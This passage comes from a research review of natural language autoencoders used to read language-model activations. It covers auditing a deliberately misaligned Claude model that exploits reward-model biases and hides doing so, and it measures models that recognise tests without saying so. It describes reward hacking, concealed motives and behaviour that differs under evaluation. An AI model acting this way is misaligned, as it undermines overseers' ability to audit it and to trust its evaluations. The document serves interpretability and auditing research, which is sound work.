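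Other researchers have found that NLAs can extract information that a model doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3 8B to identify the native language of people writing essays in English, the period when a book was written, and a blogger's age group. For almost every wording of the questions, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions contained the word at 14–27% of positions, even though the NLAs had been trained on versions of the models that hadn't yet learned to keep the secret. The hints may have helped the verbaliser guess, but it still named a word that the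 models themselves avoided.

### Finding a hidden motive

To test whether NLAs help with a whole investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic first trained it on fake documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the documents, the programs that score AI answers during training share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

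An AI agent then questioned the model to explain its odd behaviour, and succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions included a label for this as a known bias of the scoring programs.

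This result is useful to auditors, but it is weaker evidence about what the model was thinking as it wrote the recipe. The NLA's training data didn't include the fake documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the same knowledge of the invented study. It might have detected chocolate in a recipe and added the link to the study from that knowledge. The result also depended on the choice of layer, as NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the scoring programs that were supposed to have them.

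### Does Claude suspect more tests than it mentions?

Developers usually measure awareness of testing by searching a model's written reasoning for statements that it may be in a test, which can miss a great deal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests as tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Its later answers don't settle what it thought during the tests, because the question gave it a reason to look for clues it might not have put together before.

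NLAs can describe the activations from the time. Each description is hundreds of tokens long, so describing every token of a long transcript would take too much computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript. Another model judged whether each description referred directly to a test, and a transcript counted as "aware" if at least one description did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand, and the model's judgments matched theirs 97% of the time.

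By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested during 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test. The researchers could not check these figures directly, so they made three comparisons in which the model's suspicion should differ.

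| Comparison | Expected result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and real use | More awareness in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, in 7 of which the model never mentioned testing; below 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations |
| Steering towards and away from awareness of testing | More awareness, then less | Moved in the expected direction on all six sets of tests |
| Original prompts and more realistic versions | Less awareness with realistic prompts | Equal or lower on all 11 sets, though several differences could be chance |

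Claude rewrote the prompts as ordinary requests to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown chemical became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to testing. The percentages are harder to interpret, because a transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test. Suppose each description had a 1 in 1,000 chance of referring to a test by mistake, independently of the others. About 5% of transcripts would then count as aware, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.05. With a 1 in 100 chance, the figure would be about 40%. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such mistakes are rare there, but they could be more common in text that resembles an exam. The researchers warn that a rate of 20% doesn't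 mean the model has a credence of 20%.

The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower figure than the model's written statements did. The 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of it. The absence of suspicion in an NLA's descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

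The judge's standard for awareness also matters. The judge counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise the format of a task without believing that anyone was testing it, just as a tutor can recognise an exam question that a student has brought for help. The researchers also checked 50 real coding sessions, and two counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the idea of a test was probably active because it was the topic.

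### Independent tests

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that gives researchers a way to check such readings. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 0.1% when the instructions said that this was not an evaluation, so it depended on more than the format of the questions. It appeared less reliably on other kinds of test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared only 5% of the time, although the original model had more often expressed suspicion about the purpose of those requests than about exam questions.

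The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They used probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation favours. The best version of each had a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where guessing gives 0.5, and none was reliable on all four. They didn't try an NLA. Doing so would be a valuable next step and might not take much retraining, since Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model.

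Denamganaï measured how well NLA descriptions help a reader distinguish a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and eight false versions with one or two details changed. Another model then tried to pick out the true one. On a scale from 0% (the evidence was no help) to 100% (perfect rankings), NLA descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, while the transcripts scored 92–100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, scoring 58–74% for Qwen. They conveyed the topic but lost most of the detail, which is a problem if we need to distinguish "this is a test" from "this is about a test".

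NLAs also seem poor at revealing why a model gave an answer. In another of Denamganaï's experiments, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had an AI agent predict whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs gave the agent no advantage over reading the transcript alone. This matters for belief because, on most accounts, a system's beliefs affect what it would do in other circumstances.

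Hu and Greenblatt tested whether NLAs for three open models could reveal the unwritten reasoning behind maths answers. On the easiest problems that Gemma 3 27B got right, only 16% of the descriptions looked at all like a chain of reasoning. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problems alone. The best of ten invented descriptions produced reconstructions as good as those from the real description, so even the apparent reasoning could have been a guess based on the problem.

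Some of these faults may be fixable. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. But when they used the same rewards and penalties throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague. Training for longer on reconstruction didn't solve the problem, and it made the descriptions worse at revealing the methods a model had used on maths problems. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) had some success with a different objective, in which a description has to predict the range of activations it could fit instead of a single one.

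### A belief, a suspicion or an active concept?

Suppose an NLA's description of an activation includes the words "this looks like a test". The model might believe it is in a test, with a credence of, say, 0.9, or only suspect it, with a credence of 0.3. The concept of a test might also be active for another reason, such as a user asking for help designing one. Chalmers's work on thought logs showed that we need to find the attitude as well as the content, but the verbaliser's wording is not a reliable guide to the attitude.

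The three comparisons by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't settle this. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way. Rewriting an exam question as a chemist's message makes it look less artificial and removes evidence of a test, so both explanations predict the same result.

An experiment could separate them by using situations in which the topic, the appearance and the evidence point in different directions:

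| Situation | If the NLA detects the topic | If it detects artificial style | If it detects belief in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real user wants help designing a safety test | High | Low | Low |
| A real customer sends a stilted, exam-like request, with convincing proof that it is real | Low | High | Low |
| A natural-looking task never mentions testing, but the agent finds that the customer's records are computer-generated fakes | Low | Low | High |

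If the readings followed the last column, the next step would be to test whether the state affects decisions as a credence would. Researchers could tell the coding agent, whose database may or may not be real, that it will lose 100 points for careless damage if the database is real and nothing if it is fake. They could then offer it precautions in exchange for different numbers of points. If the agent accepts those values, the most it will give up reveals its credence that the database is real. An agent that gives up at most 10 points has a credence of 0.1 and firmly believes that the task is staged, while one that gives up as many as 70 has a credence of 0.7 and only suspects it. Varying the penalty for damage would also help to distinguish belief from mere acceptance.

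Finally, the researchers could change "staged" to "genuine" in the description and steer the agent with the difference, as they did with the rabbit and the mouse. For comparison, they would make an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as the programming language. If the first edit only made the agent write less about tests, the NLA would probably have found an active concept. If it made the agent willing to give up as many as 80 points instead of 10, and the irrelevant edit did not, the NLA would have found a state that works like a belief about whether the database is real.
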